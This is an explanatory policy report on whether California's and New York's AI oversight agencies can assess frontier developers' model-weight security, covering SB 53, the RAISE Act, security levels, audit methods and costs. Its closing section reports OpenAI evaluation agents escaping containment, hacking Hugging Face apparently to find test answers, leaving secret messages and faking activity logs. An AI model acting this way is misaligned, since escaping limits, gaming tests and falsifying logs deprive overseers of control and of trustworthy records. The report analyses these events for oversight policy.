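# Can California's and New York's AI oversight agencies judge how well frontier developers protect their model weights?

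## What are model weights, and what must developers tell the two states about protecting them?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer trains a model by adjusting these numbers, billions of them in a large system, until the model produces useful output from the text or images it receives. California and New York have each passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to describe publicly how they protect their weights from theft and tampering, and to send certain other reports to a state agency. How much either agency could learn about the quality of that protection depends first on what the laws require developers to disclose.

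### Why anyone would steal them

Model weights are stored as computer files, and a copy works as well as the original. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without having paid to train it, which saves a lot of money. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to the bill's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

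A thief also escapes the developer's controls. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can do neither with a copy on somebody else's machines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the bill that became California's law, that people who have an openly published model's code and parameters can easily alter it. A thief could alter a stolen model too, using some further training to remove its refusals to help with a weapon, for example. SB 1047 would have required every developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" in an emergency, but even that requirement covered only copies under the developer's control.

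The hardest thieves to stop are state attackers, meaning hacking operations that a national government runs or backs. SB 1047's drafters probably had them in mind when they included the security term "advanced persistent threat" in the bill. They defined it as an adversary with great expertise and resources who uses several methods of attack (including "cyber, physical, and deception") to gain a lasting presence in an organization's systems and take information out. Each of these traits helps the attacker get past a different defense. Attackers with enough skill and money can find or buy software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, so prompt patching does not help. A company with excellent network security can still lose its weights through a bribed engineer or a tampered server. And an intruder who can stay in the systems for months can wait until someone transfers the weights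 carelessly.

The developer cannot keep the weights locked away, because its researchers and servers need them every day. Security specialists grade defenses by the most capable attacker they can stop, with the best-resourced national governments at the top of the scale.

### Two laws and whom they cover

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report made transparency its central recommendation. That report led to SB 53, which the Assembly committee called "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.

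New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she announced an agreement with lawmakers to change it. They did so through a chapter amendment, which New York uses to revise a law the governor has just signed. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It repealed the December text and replaced it with one much closer to SB 53. The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

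Both laws use the same two thresholds to decide which companies they cover. Under the first, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and a company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. Later rounds of training count toward the total, so a company that used 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has crossed the threshold.

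The other threshold is revenue. A frontier developer counts as a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish an account of how they secure their weights. A start-up with low revenue and no rich parent company could therefore hold weights as dangerous as anyone's without having to publish one. California's lawmakers widened this gap by raising the threshold from $100 million while the bill was moving through the legislature. New York's law applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operated in the state.

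Neither statute names the companies it covers, so lists of them come from commentators. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The law firm Alston & Bird listed the same five for New York, but it was applying the December version of the RAISE Act, which set its threshold by spending on computing rather than by revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely to be covered, since The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) identifies both among the developers that must register with New York by January 1, 2027. Registration should settle most of the doubt, because the state will publish the names of those who file.

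### The weight-security clause

The account of weight security is one part of a longer document, the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. Both laws define that risk by its scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and by its cause, such as a model's expert-level help with a biological weapon. The framework must deal with ten subjects. The seventh, in identical words in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is this:

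> "Cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer"

The clause ends by including both insiders and outsiders. The two states introduce the ten subjects in slightly different words. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two frameworks "identical". The subjects are the same, but "in detail" lets New York at least argue that two sentences of generalities are not enough.

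Neither law sets a level of security that a developer must reach. The Assembly committee said that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but the developer picks which ones. It must also explain how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, so the statutes do mention adequacy but leave the developer to judge it.

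The clause also does not specify whom the defenses should stop. "Internal or external parties" covers a careless employee, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service, so a framework that deals convincingly with the first two but omits the third would seem to satisfy it. "Modification or transfer" leaves out an intruder who runs the model on the company's own machines without changing or copying the weights.

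Neither statute defines "unreleased". The word plainly excludes weights that a developer has published for anyone to download, but with most commercial models the company sells access and keeps the weights. On one reading, those weights stay unreleased for as long as the company keeps them to itself. On another, the model is released on the day customers can use it, and the clause then stops applying to its weights. The first reading fits the phrase itself, in which "unreleased" describes the weights. The second fits the requirement in both laws that developers publish "the release date of the frontier model", a date that doesn't depend on whether the weights are public. The difference matters because a model in commercial use typically runs on many more machines than one still in the laboratory, which gives a thief more places to try to steal the weights.

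The public may not see everything the clause does cover, because a developer may redact its published framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. There is good reason to allow redactions, since a detailed public plan of a company's defenses would help attackers. But they are likely to make weight security one of the least detailed parts of the public document.

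Lawmakers in both states had considered stronger wording. The table compares the two laws with SB 1047 and with the RAISE Act as Hochul first signed it in December (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Roughly, SB 1047 defines "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and the December RAISE Act defines it as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damage.

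| Text | Duty concerning security | Attackers named | When theft of weights is a reportable incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Put reasonable protections in place before training; hire an outside auditor every year | Advanced persistent threats and "other sophisticated actors" | When it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 (since replaced) | Describe and implement reasonable protections that appropriately reduce the risk | "Sophisticated actors" | When it gives demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm |
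| SB 53 (in force) | Describe practices and follow them | None | When death or bodily injury results |
| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Describe practices in detail and follow them | None | When death or bodily injury results |

The Assembly committee attributed the narrowing of SB 53 to "opposition concerns", and the changes it listed include the loss of independent audits that were to begin in 2030. Hochul's complaint about specificity is also partly justified, because "reasonable" and "appropriately" are vague, and a developer could not know in advance whether its defenses met those standards. But the amendment removed the standard for weight security, when lawmakers could have made it more specific.

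### A true claim and adequate security

In both states, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework as well as publish it. Suppose a framework requires two employees to approve every copy of the weights. A regulator could check whether the developer follows this rule, including whether the system refuses a copy with only one approval and whether it did so all of last year. The regulator could also ask whether the rule is good enough, since an intelligence service might recruit two employees or break into the server that enforces it. A company can follow its published framework exactly and still be an easy target for such a service.

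In either state, the attorney general may seek civil penalties from a large frontier developer that fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with it. California's penalties are up to $1 million per violation. New York's are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The ban on false statements does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so an honest and careful misjudgment of how strong a defense is would probably not violate it. There is no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

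Regulators can judge whether a developer's defenses are adequate mainly against what the developer has chosen to claim about them. If a framework promises that the defenses will withstand state attackers, weak defenses make the promise a false statement or a broken commitment, which gives a regulator a legal reason to ask how strong they are. A regulator can hold a developer to far less if it promises only "industry-standard safeguards." National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide, advises companies to make sure their public commitments match their actual practices. A company can do this by improving its practices or by promising less. If it later decides to promise less, it must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, but neither law requires a regulator to approve the change.

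Both laws define a framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so one could reply that a plan incapable of mitigating anything is not a framework, and that its developer has violated the law by failing to publish a "compliant document". This argument might work against an empty plan. It seems unlikely to work against a competent plan that would stop criminals but not a nation-state, because neither law specifies how much security is enough.

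The developer publishes the framework on its website. Reports of critical safety incidents, which are serious events that both laws define, go to a state agency. Large developers also periodically send that agency confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they have assessed in their internal use of their models. In California the agency is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). In New York it is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers.

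## What would an agency have to do to judge a developer's weight security?

Before an agency could judge a developer's weight security, it would have to decide which attackers the defenses should stop and how much proof to ask for, because the statutes specify neither. Regulators in some other high-risk industries have a security standard to work from, but the agencies in California and New York would have to borrow one. The obvious candidate comes from RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. RAND has also studied how compliance regimes enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors.

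### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) grades defenses on a scale of security levels from SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that the defenses should be able to stop. The report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Some methods exploit software, while others rely on people, equipment or buildings. The report also estimates how feasible each method would be for attackers of different ability.

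| Level | Attackers the defenses should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The same government could be behind an SL4 attack or an SL5 attack, depending on how badly it wants the weights. An intelligence service with hundreds of targets will put limited resources into each, and good defenses may lead it to try somewhere else. But if a government makes one company's weights its top priority, the service can keep trying for years and use its best methods, including ones it has been saving.

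A developer's security level depends on its weakest point, so an assessor has to examine more than software. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, sorts the work needed for SL5 into hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations.

RAND's benchmarks for each level were preliminary, and other specialists have since worked on the top level, SL5. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers AI data centers. They define SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions. An agency that adopted the standard could therefore certify only that a developer's security could plausibly stop such operations.

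*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends RAND's approach to the ideas behind a model, identifying 44 methods of attack and proposing five more levels of protection. A thief can take some of these insights from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The two state laws cover weights but not these insights, so an agency could correctly find a developer's weights secure while a rival was learning how to train a similar model.

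### Where developers stand now

Outsiders have to estimate which security level developers have reached. A leader of the SL5 Task Force, which is drawing up plans for the top level, said in the 2025 talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* that nobody had publicly stated developers' levels. She also said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

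The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would be enough against criminals and insiders but not against nation-states. Even that rating may be too high in some areas. The same essay describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach its Mythos Preview model on the day the model's limited release began. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but a company at SL3 should have good control over what its contractors can reach.

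There is more agreement about the top of the scale. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, states that the best current practice falls short of SL5. The institute runs the task force, so it has some interest in stressing the gap, but Anthropic's account points the same way. In a progress report on its security goals, Anthropic wrote that it had mostly built prototypes of environments cut off from outside networks and had put off the matching physical security in favor of other work, though it had begun to put some of the necessary controls into production.

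An agency should therefore be skeptical from the start if a developer claims it can withstand attacks by the most capable states. A claim that it can stop criminals is more believable, and the agency has a better chance of checking it.

### Three depths of assessment

The cheapest way to assess a developer is a document review, which in this reference means reading the developer's framework, any reports it has filed and its other public statements. The assessor must know security well enough to notice what is missing, but does not need access to the company.

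A careful reader can catch contradictions, as when a company promises to protect its weights from "all" attackers but excludes foreign governments in a definition ten pages later. But many frameworks are too vague to contradict themselves. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria. It calculates that a company adopting every leading practice found among its peers would score only 51 percent, almost triple the median. It also reports difficulty determining whether companies had kept their commitments.

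An agency would also learn from comparing versions of the same document. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and checked whether developers' own accounts of their revisions identified the changes. Where such accounts existed, they failed to clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes. For security commitments, the figure was 55 percent of 29 changes. These numbers depend on judgment, since language models did much of the coding and no other person coded the changes independently. Still, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and an agency that read only the current version would miss these changes.

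An assessor cannot detect a plausible lie by reviewing documents alone. If a developer falsely claimed to have a two-person rule for copying weights, its description could read exactly like a description of a real rule. The assessor would need to do an evidence check, which means inspecting records and systems for proof that the developer does what it describes.

For the two-person rule, an assessor could take the log of every copy made last year, choose 30 entries at random and check each for both approvals. If one copy in ten lacked the second approval, the sample would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one such copy. If one in a hundred lacked it, the chance would be about 26 percent. The assessor could also watch an engineer attempt a copy with one approval and see whether the system refused. These checks would show if the rule had never been put into practice,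 and would probably show if employees often ignored it. They could also reveal that the rule covered the main storage system but not the backups.

The log is a weak point because the developer supplies it. Someone who copied weights through a system that kept no log would leave no record for an assessor to sample. The assessor can reduce this problem by comparing records from separate systems, such as approvals, network traffic and building entry, but that takes time and people who have run large computing systems.

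Another company may also hold some of the evidence. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's policy at the time allowed weaker protection against "insiders", but that this word did not cover employees of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. On that reading, Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from people it neither hired nor supervised, and an assessor who saw only Anthropic's records could not tell whether it had kept that promise.

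An assessor also has to protect the evidence it collects. An agency that held detailed descriptions of several developers' defenses would become a target for attackers. It might be safer for the agency to inspect the most sensitive records at each company and take away only its conclusions.

Even if an evidence check shows that every control works as the developer describes, an attacker may find a way around all of them. In a technical test, specialists look for such a way by trying to reach the weights using agreed methods, while the assessor watches how far they get and whether the company notices.

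Financial regulators have long used an ambitious version of this, called threat-led testing. The best-known schemes are the Bank of England's CBEST and the European Union's TIBER-EU. Researchers first work out which groups are likely to attack a particular bank and how those groups operate. Testers then use the same methods to attack the bank's live systems, and only a few people at the bank know about the test. Afterwards, the testers and the bank's defenders review the attack together, and the bank plans its repairs.

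At an AI developer, the testers could try to steal a harmless file stored alongside the weights and under the same protections, so the real weights never had to move. They would need written permission from the developer and probably from its cloud providers, since breaking into a computer without permission is a crime. They would also need a way to stop at once if they were about to disrupt the company's service. Few people have the skills for this, and fewer also understand how developers store and run large models.

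### One claim in Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework offers a real claim on which to try these methods. Anthropic introduced it shortly before SB 53 took effect as the document it would use to comply with that law and other regulations. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Version 2 of the compliance framework, dated July 24, 2026, contains this sentence, which Zhu reproduces:

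> "Security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness."

The passage also mentions penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in), programs for reporting software flaws, assessments of risks from third parties, and rehearsals for security incidents.

A document review would show how much the sentence leaves open. "Regularly" could mean every month or every three years. An "independent" reviewer could be an outside firm or another department at Anthropic. The sentence also does not identify the controls or the attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's ASL-3 safeguards, which it aimed at non-state attackers when it introduced them. If "effectiveness" still means effectiveness against those attackers, the claim could be true even if a foreign intelligence service could beat the defenses.

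An analyst could also compare the sentence with Anthropic's earlier commitment. Until February 2026, as Zhu shows, the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to develop plans for auditing its security program. Anthropic expected the plans to include independent checks of its threat analysis, an audit of a sample of controls, and periodic testing by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the passage. Zhu treats the commitment as relocated to the compliance framework, because the sentence above preserves part of it, but found that Anthropic did not mention the move in its account of the revision. The analyst could fairly conclude that the public commitment had become less specific, though Anthropic might still be running the same audits.

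The framework's history is harder to follow. Anthropic's published list of changes does not mention the security section. But Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from the site where it posts the framework, so readers cannot compare them. An agency that obtained the old texts could easily compare them.

In an evidence check, the assessor would ask for the test reports themselves, along with the contracts, the instructions to the testers and the record of repairs. The assessor could then choose 20 controls that protect the weights and ask who last tested each one, when, and what happened afterwards. If nobody had ever tested eight of them, the developer's statement about testing would be hard to defend. The contracts would show whether the testers were outsiders, and the instructions would show whether they had examined the systems that hold weights or only the office network.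 The assessor could not easily judge how good the testers were, because a report with no serious findings may reflect either strong defenses or a tight testing budget.

A technical test would give the agency its own result to compare with those reports. If its testers reached the harmless file by a route that Anthropic's reviewers had recently approved, the agency would have good reason to doubt that the reviews were effective. But the sentence might still be true, because it describes a process and its purpose. Anthropic could truthfully reply that it had tested its controls regularly and had them independently reviewed, and that the reviewers had missed something. A technical test would be more useful for checking a claim about results, such as a promise that no single employee can copy the weights.

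### An estimate of staff and cost

The estimate below assumes five to eight covered developers, Brookings's range for California. The team sizes, durations and prices are also assumptions, chosen to show the scale of the work. The best replacements for them would come from records of completed CBEST and TIBER-EU tests.

Suppose the agency reads every developer's documents and checks its evidence each year, and runs a technical test of each one every three years. Each test lasts 24 weeks, including the research beforehand and the review of repairs. The agency hires eight outside testers for each test and assigns two of its own staff to supervise them.

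| Task | Work per developer | How often | Person-weeks a year, five to eight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 2 people × 2 weeks = 4 | Every year | 20–32 |
| Evidence check | 4 people × 8 weeks = 32 | Every year | 160–256 |
| Supervising a technical test | 2 people × 24 weeks = 48 | Every three years | 80–128 |
| Carrying out a technical test | 8 people × 24 weeks = 192 | Every three years | 320–512 |

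The agency's own staff would do the work in the top three rows, which comes to 260 to 416 person-weeks a year. At 44 working weeks per person, that is about 6 to 9.5 full-time specialists. At $250,000 each per year, including benefits and overhead, they would cost $1.5 million to $2.4 million. Outside testers at $10,000 a week would add $3.2 million to $5.1 million, for an estimated total of $4.7 million to $7.5 million a year.

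Most of the uncertainty in the cost estimate comes from the technical tests. Testing every developer annually would triple the testers' bill to between $9.6 million and $15.4 million. But under the bank schemes, the bank normally hires and pays the testers, and if an agency could arrange the same with developers, it would mainly pay for its own staff. The estimate also omits secure offices, security clearances and legal advice. If California and New York each did this work separately, together they would spend twice as much to examine largely the same companies.

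Document review would take less than a year of one person's full-time work, so an agency with a single good analyst could do it properly. Evidence checks need a team that covers several specialties, which the total headcount doesn't show. Someone who can audit cloud permissions may know little about the physical security of a data center or how companies vet their staff. A team of six might have only one person who understood each subject, and the agency would struggle to replace anyone who left for a better-paid job at a developer.

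### What a passed test proves

If testers fail to reach the weights, the agency learns only that those people failed with the methods they tried in the weeks they had. How far it can generalize from that depends partly on how much of the system they covered. Suppose 2 percent of the possible routes into a system are open, and testers try 50 routes chosen at random. The chance that all 50 are closed is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. Good testers choose much better than at random, so the real chance of missing every opening should be lower. But according to the Institute for Progress, leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code, and no team could examine more than a small part of that in 24 weeks.

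More time would not remove the larger difficulty, which is that testers cannot act like a top state attacker. They may send an employee a fake email, but they cannot threaten the employee's family, spend five years getting an agent hired, or secretly alter equipment at a supplier that has not agreed to the test. The SL5 definition that Thiergart and colleagues use also includes attacker expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. Testers hired on the open market will not have that expertise, and a state agency is unlikely to know enough about it to write a realistic attack plan. *AI Security Priorities (2026)*, a research agenda for the field, describes protecting weights from top-tier adversaries as "one of the hardest problems in AI security", and judging whether a developer has solved it is difficult for much the same reasons.

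Test results also go out of date. A developer may add a data center or change its software the week after a test ends, which could open a new route to the weights.

A failed test is much easier to interpret than a passed one. If eight contractors can reach the weights in a few months, a well-funded intelligence service presumably could too. The agency can then reject any claim to SL4 or SL5 until the developer has fixed the problem and passed another test. Sometimes the agency would not need to run a test. If it adopted a standard that required isolated systems for SL5, it could reject a developer's claim to SL5 when the developer's own progress report said those systems were still prototypes.

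If a company passed the test, the agency could still report which methods the testers used, how long they spent and how quickly the company noticed them. Together with a good evidence check, this could support a finding that the defenses would probably stop criminals about as skilled as the testers. For state attackers, the agency could reasonably say only that it had looked for certain weaknesses and had not found them.

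## What may Cal OES demand and do under SB 53?

Under SB 53, Cal OES receives reports from AI developers but has no power to demand the evidence it would need to check those reports. Cal OES coordinates California's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other emergencies. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) created section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which sets out most of the agency's duties concerning AI developers.

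### Incident reports

Cal OES must set up a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could fit this on one page. Cal OES could add questions to its form, but the section doesn't require developers to answer them.

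Every frontier developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, even if the developer's revenue is too low to require it to publish a framework. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority. That authority could be the police, so Cal OES may not be the first to hear about the most urgent incidents.

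Fifteen days is often too short to investigate a serious intrusion, so the first report will probably leave a lot out. A developer that later learns more, such as how the intruders reached its weights, "may" file an amended report but does not have to.

Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. The law does not specify what a review involves.

### Confidential summaries

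Large frontier developers must send Cal OES summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, unless they choose "another reasonable schedule" and notify it in writing. An earlier version of the bill would have made the full assessments public, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

Cal OES could learn something about weight security from the summaries, but only where it involves risks from internal use. For example, a developer that lets AI agents work inside its network might assess whether an agent could copy its own weights to an outside server. The developer could reasonably leave out an attack by a foreign intelligence service, because that is not clearly a risk from internal use.

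Cal OES must protect the summaries from unauthorized access and restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The law does not require anyone to review them. Cal OES's staff can presumably read them anyway, but if a summary is too vague to be useful, they have no right to see the assessment it summarizes.

### Secrecy, sharing and the federal alternative

The legislature exempted incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public-records law because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is sensible for anything that describes a company's defenses, but it also means that outsiders cannot see what developers have filed or how carefully Cal OES has read it.

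Cal OES may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before doing so, it must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. If a developer reported an attack by a foreign government, Cal OES might help most by sending the report to federal agencies, which know far more about such attackers. The list of recipients does not include other states, so it is unclear whether Cal OES could send the same report to DIGIT in New York. The provision also does not mention internal-use summaries.

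Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report of anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because SB 53 covers so few companies, the agency may have to leave out most of the detail to avoid identifying them.

Cal OES may also adopt a regulation that lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's. The regulation would designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document at least roughly as strict as SB 53. A developer could then declare that it would follow the federal standard. Meeting that standard would count as complying with section 22757.13, and failing to meet it would violate SB 53. The federal standard need not require any reports to California, so Cal OES could receive fewer reports than it does now. Cal OES would have to revoke its regulation if the federal standard no longer met the conditions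 for designation.

### Powers that SB 53 does not give Cal OES

Choosing a federal reporting standard is the only subject on which SB 53 expressly allows Cal OES to write regulations. It gives the agency none of the powers that regulators usually rely on to check security:

- Cal OES has no power to inspect a developer's offices, data centers or computer systems.
- It has no power to audit a developer or to make one hire an outside auditor.
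- It cannot compel a developer to hand over documents, such as access logs or the results of penetration tests. Nor can it demand the unredacted text of a framework.
- It cannot set security standards or order a developer to fix a weakness.

Cal OES can therefore do a document review, using the published framework and whatever the developer has filed. It could do an evidence check or a technical test only if the developer agreed. SB 53 does not prevent Cal OES from asking, and a developer confident in its defenses might agree, but a developer could also refuse in order to hide weaknesses.

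Commentators disagree about how much checking the law allows. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, complains that there is "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more positive and describes an approach that "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". On Cal OES and weight security, ARI's description is closer to the text of the law.

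### The Attorney General's role

Only the California Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The amount depends on the severity of the violation. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. A large frontier developer risks a penalty if it fails to follow its own framework, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to publish or send a required document.

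All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalty section covers only large ones, so a smaller developer that fails to report faces no penalty under that section.

Whistleblowers also have more reason to go to the Attorney General than to Cal OES. SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation, or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. It does not name Cal OES as a recipient, although California's general whistleblower law still applies. Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's protections before the bill passed. This matters for weight security because contractors sometimes have access to a developer's most sensitive systems.

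### What counts as a critical safety incident

Even a developer that wants to comply must first decide whether an event is a critical safety incident. SB 53 defines four kinds.

| Kind of incident | What has to happen | What else the definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering | Someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates (copies out) a frontier model's weights without authorization | Death or bodily injury results |
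| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm results |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | It causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception by a model | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The condition that weight theft must cause injury to be reportable was a late change. The Assembly committee's list of amendments includes narrowing some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm". The San Francisco Public Press summarized the practical effect in a heading as "no harm, no need to report".

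Suppose a foreign intelligence service secretly copies a frontier model's weights in March, and the developer finds out in June. The service has not yet used the model, and nobody has been hurt. The copying is exfiltration, but it does not count as weight theft under the definition because it has not caused a death or injury. It does not count as loss of control either, for the same reason, even if one thinks a developer has lost control of a model that somebody else can run.

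The catastrophic-harm category is slightly harder to rule out, because SB 53 counts damage to intangible property and a developer might value its weights at more than the $1 billion threshold. But the harm must come from an incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A model does none of these when a spy copies it. The copy is arguably outside its developer's control, but "evading" seems to describe an act by the model, not by a thief. The developer also still has its own copy, and the law excludes any fall in the value of its shares.

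The deception category does not fit either, because the spies, not the model, deceived the developer. It might fit if the developer's own AI agent had disabled the alarms and sent the weights out.

So the developer would not have to tell Cal OES about the theft. The 24-hour rule would not change this, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If someone used the stolen model the following January in an attack that injured people, the theft would become reportable, but the developer's 15 days to report it would start only when it discovered the connection. An intelligence service would have strong reason to conceal which model it had used. Even if the developer discovered the connection immediately, the state would have lost seven months in which it could have alerted federal agencies.

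This fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature says timely reports are essential for authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and stolen weights are an emerging risk from the day of the theft.

The act's whistleblower chapter has a broader definition, under which weight theft also counts if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property". That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not change what developers must report to Cal OES.

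### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 tested the definition. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing experimental models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents got out. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets.

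According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

Cal OES decided that OpenAI did not have to report the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. An agency spokesperson later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

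Snow's answer looks right for three of the four kinds of incident. There were no reports that the agents had stolen a frontier model's weights, or that anyone had died or been injured. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An autonomous cyberattack can be a catastrophic risk, but nothing Hugging Face described came close to the scale the law requires.

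Whether the agents' behavior qualifies as deception by a model is less clear. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. If OpenAI relied on those logs for monitoring, faking them looks very much like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. The definition excludes behavior in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed this evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The deception must also have demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. One could argue that it did, because hundreds of agents had just carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered.

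Snow spoke about two weeks before METR's findings came out, so he may not have known about the faked logs. Cal OES could not have required OpenAI to provide the logs, so it had to judge whether an incident was reportable from what OpenAI and Hugging Face had chosen to disclose.

The same problem affects weight security. In its own August 26 report, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had compromised parts of its research infrastructure, as well as Hugging Face's systems. An agency judging OpenAI's defenses would want to know whether those parts held model weights or gave the agents a way to reach them. SB 53 does not let Cal OES require an answer. The outside investigation might not help, because METR and its partner Redwood Research had agreed with OpenAI not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked.

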